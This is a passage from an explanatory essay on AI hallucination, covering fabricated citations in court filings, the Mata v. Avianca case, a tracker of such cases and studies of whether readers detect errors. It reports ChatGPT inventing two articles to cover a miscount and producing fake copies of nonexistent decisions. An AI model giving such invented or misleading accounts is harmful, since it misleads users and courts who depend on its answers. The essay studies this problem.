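His remark about surprising errors is easier to defend. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* (2025), researchers had ChatGPT search for papers on dental implants. It said it had found 13 suitable articles but listed only 11. When they asked about the other two, it invented two articles. A research assistant who had miscounted would almost certainly have corrected the number, since inventing papers would take more effort and could end a career.

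Errors are also harder to detect from a chat model's tone than from a person's. A person who half remembers a date tends to hesitate, whereas a chat model often states a wrong date as fluently as a right one.

A model's errors can also repeat in a way that one person's can't. If doctors and a model each get 5% of questions wrong, two doctors who err independently will both be wrong on only 0.25%. In the study of post-trained models by Huang and colleagues, chat models repeated a confident false answer 68% of the time when asked again. At that rate, asking the model twice would produce the same error on about 3.4% of questions. Real doctors share textbooks and habits, so their errors aren't fully independent, but a second opinion from a colleague is still more useful than one from the same model.

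Everyone else who asks the model may get the same wrong answer. Two users who compare answers could take their agreement as confirmation.

### Invented cases in court

Court filings show hallucination in practice, because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check citations and judges record what they find. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline, lawyers in New York used ChatGPT for legal research. They filed a document citing at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with invented quotations. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

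Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives two earlier counts, and Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, gives a later one.

| Date | Cases listed | New cases per day since the previous count |
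|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The list grew faster in early 2026 than in late 2025 and has kept roughly the same pace since. It doesn't show how often legal research with AI goes wrong, because nobody knows how many filings used AI with no problem noticed. More lawyers use these tools each year and courts have learned what to look for, so the list could grow faster even if each new model invents fewer cases.

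It also doesn't show that lawyers who use AI make more errors than lawyers who don't. That would require checking a random sample of filings from both groups. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and co-authors in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, but the study measured the tools, not the finished work of the lawyers who use them.

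The kinds of error matter as well as the number. Social Science Space reports that invented citations were the most common problem up to December 2025, followed by problems such as misrepresented precedents and false quotations. A quick search exposes an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to find out that a filing misdescribes it. If tools stop inventing cases but keep misdescribing real ones, the remaining errors will be harder to find, much as Bender predicted.

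Courts put the responsibility on the person who signs the filing. The judge in *Mata* fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), an American appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026) argues that a scientist who includes an invented reference can in some circumstances be guilty of misconduct under US federal rules.

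Such penalties give people a reason to check, but the model faces none when it invents a case. Even among professionals, the penalties haven't stopped the problem. Vaquill AI counted 14 American cases involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

People without lawyers account for even more of the American cases, 885 compared with 587. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the list for Stanford Law School, attributes this to the cost of legal representation, which leaves people dependent on free or cheap AI tools (quoted in Willison, 2025). These users are also the least able to recognise a false citation.

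### Whether readers can tell

A model's error rate would matter less if readers could spot its mistakes. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can do this, using pairs of long factual answers. GPT-4o mini wrote both answers to each question, and the researchers added factual errors to one. Three non-expert annotators then judged which answer was better.

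The annotators chose the answer without the added errors in about 63% of pairs, chose the one with them in about 19%, and called the other 18% a tie. Excluding ties, they picked the answer without the added errors 77% of the time.

A language model can do slightly better with help. GPT-4o picked the right answer in 63% of pairs with a simple prompt, 78% with more detailed instructions alone, and 81% when it could split the answers into separate claims and check each one by searching the web. This last method builds on SAFE, a fact-checker by Wei and co-authors (2024, not the team behind TruthRL), who found that SAFE sometimes beat non-expert annotators.

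Beating crowd workers at marking errors is a modest achievement. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked a sample of the errors that crowd workers had marked in texts and found that the quality of the annotations varied, even though the workers had passed a qualification test. Findeis and colleagues cite work by Hosking and co-authors showing that people perceive fewer factual errors in more assertive texts. This is a particular problem with models that sound equally sure of everything.

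Experts do better if they read closely, but few users have the expertise or time to do that. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts* (2025), leading scientists assessed an AI-written review of research on how training one limb strengthens the other. The review seemed good at first, but they found substantial weaknesses when they read it more closely. All of them considered the references the worst part.

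Citations don't fully solve this. Nakano and colleagues worried that WebGPT's citations would make its answers look more authoritative than they were. They also had trouble measuring its hallucinations, because raters found subtle ones hard to spot. The annotators in the experiment by Findeis and colleagues had two versions to compare, but someone using a chatbot usually sees only one answer, with nothing to suggest which sentence to doubt.
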